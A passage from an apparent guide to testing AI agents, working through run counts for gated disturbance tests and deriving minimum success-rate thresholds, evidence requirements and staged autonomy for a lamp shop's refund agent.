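Suppose a tester has 100 tasks and four disturbances, and wants to run each task five times in every condition. After the clean runs, 60 tasks qualify.

| Design | Clean runs | Control runs | Disturbed runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 × 5 = 500 | – | 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Task gate without control runs | 500 | – | 60 × 5 × 4 = 1,200 | 1,700 |
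| Task gate with control runs | 500 | 60 × 5 = 300 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

Without a gate, the clean runs are already a fair comparison, because the tester hasn't removed any tasks. The gate cuts 800 runs but adds 300 control runs, so it saves 500 runs, or 20%.

The gate saves fewer runs as the agent gets better. If q tasks qualify, the gated design with control runs takes 500 + 25q runs. That is 2,500 runs when 80 tasks qualify, the same as without a gate, and 2,625 when 85 do. Leading models now solve more than 80% of OSWorld's tasks, so a gate of this kind would increase the number of runs needed to test them.

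Two other versions need fewer runs. The tester could select tasks with a single run and leave the measurement to the control runs, which would take 100 + 60 × 25 = 1,600 runs if 60 tasks qualified. Or the tester could select tasks using two of the five clean runs and keep the other three as controls, which would take 1,700 runs with 60 qualifying tasks. However, those three controls come from before the disturbed runs, so they don't protect against changes over time.

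Every task gate also leaves out some relevant results. The shop's customers will bring all 100 kinds of request, including the 40 the gate excludes, and an agent will sometimes succeed under a disturbance on a task it failed before. Testing ten of the excluded tasks, chosen at random, with control runs, would add 250 runs and give a rough idea of the missing results.

A task gate is therefore most useful for an agent with a moderate clean score. If the agent is strong, the tester can disturb every task. If it is very weak, it makes more sense to fix the agent or the test first, while still running the constraint tests and trying a few disturbances to find obvious faults.

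### Setting the threshold

The threshold for trusting an agent with real work depends on what happens when it makes a mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends release criteria that reflect how independently an agent works, how sensitive its field is and how much it can do. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that requirements should rise with autonomy, and suggest that an agent should meet minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves from a sandboxed pilot to real use.

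Ali and colleagues add the cost of errors. Their estimate of an agent's value counts the labour it saves, then subtracts the cost of supervision and the expected loss from wrong actions, among other things. A simplified version gives a threshold for the lamp shop. Suppose a correct refund saves v dollars of work, a wrong one costs L dollars, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Using the agent is worthwhile if

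pv > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + v)

With an invented saving of $4 per correct refund, the threshold varies widely.

| How the shop uses the agent | Cost of an error or review | Minimum success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A manager reviews every refund and catches every error | $1 per review | 25% |
| The agent works alone, and errors are easy to reverse | $16 per error | 80% |
| The agent works alone, and errors are hard to reverse | $96 per error | 96% |

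Review is worthwhile if the saving, 4p, exceeds its $1 cost, which requires p to be above 25%. Real managers miss some errors, especially when the agent is usually right, so the true threshold would be higher.

A high threshold also takes more evidence to meet. For the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval to reach 96%, an agent needs at least 93 runs, even if every one succeeds. Those runs should cover the range of orders the shop receives, because 93 refunds of the same lamp would show much less about how the agent handles other orders.

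An average cost is a poor guide to rare disasters. If the agent could delete the customer database, the shop should remove its permission to do so instead of looking for a success rate high enough to justify the risk. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends increasing autonomy gradually, with a "shadow mode" in which the agent handles requests but can't change anything. The shop could start in shadow mode, then let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 alone while a manager still approves larger ones.
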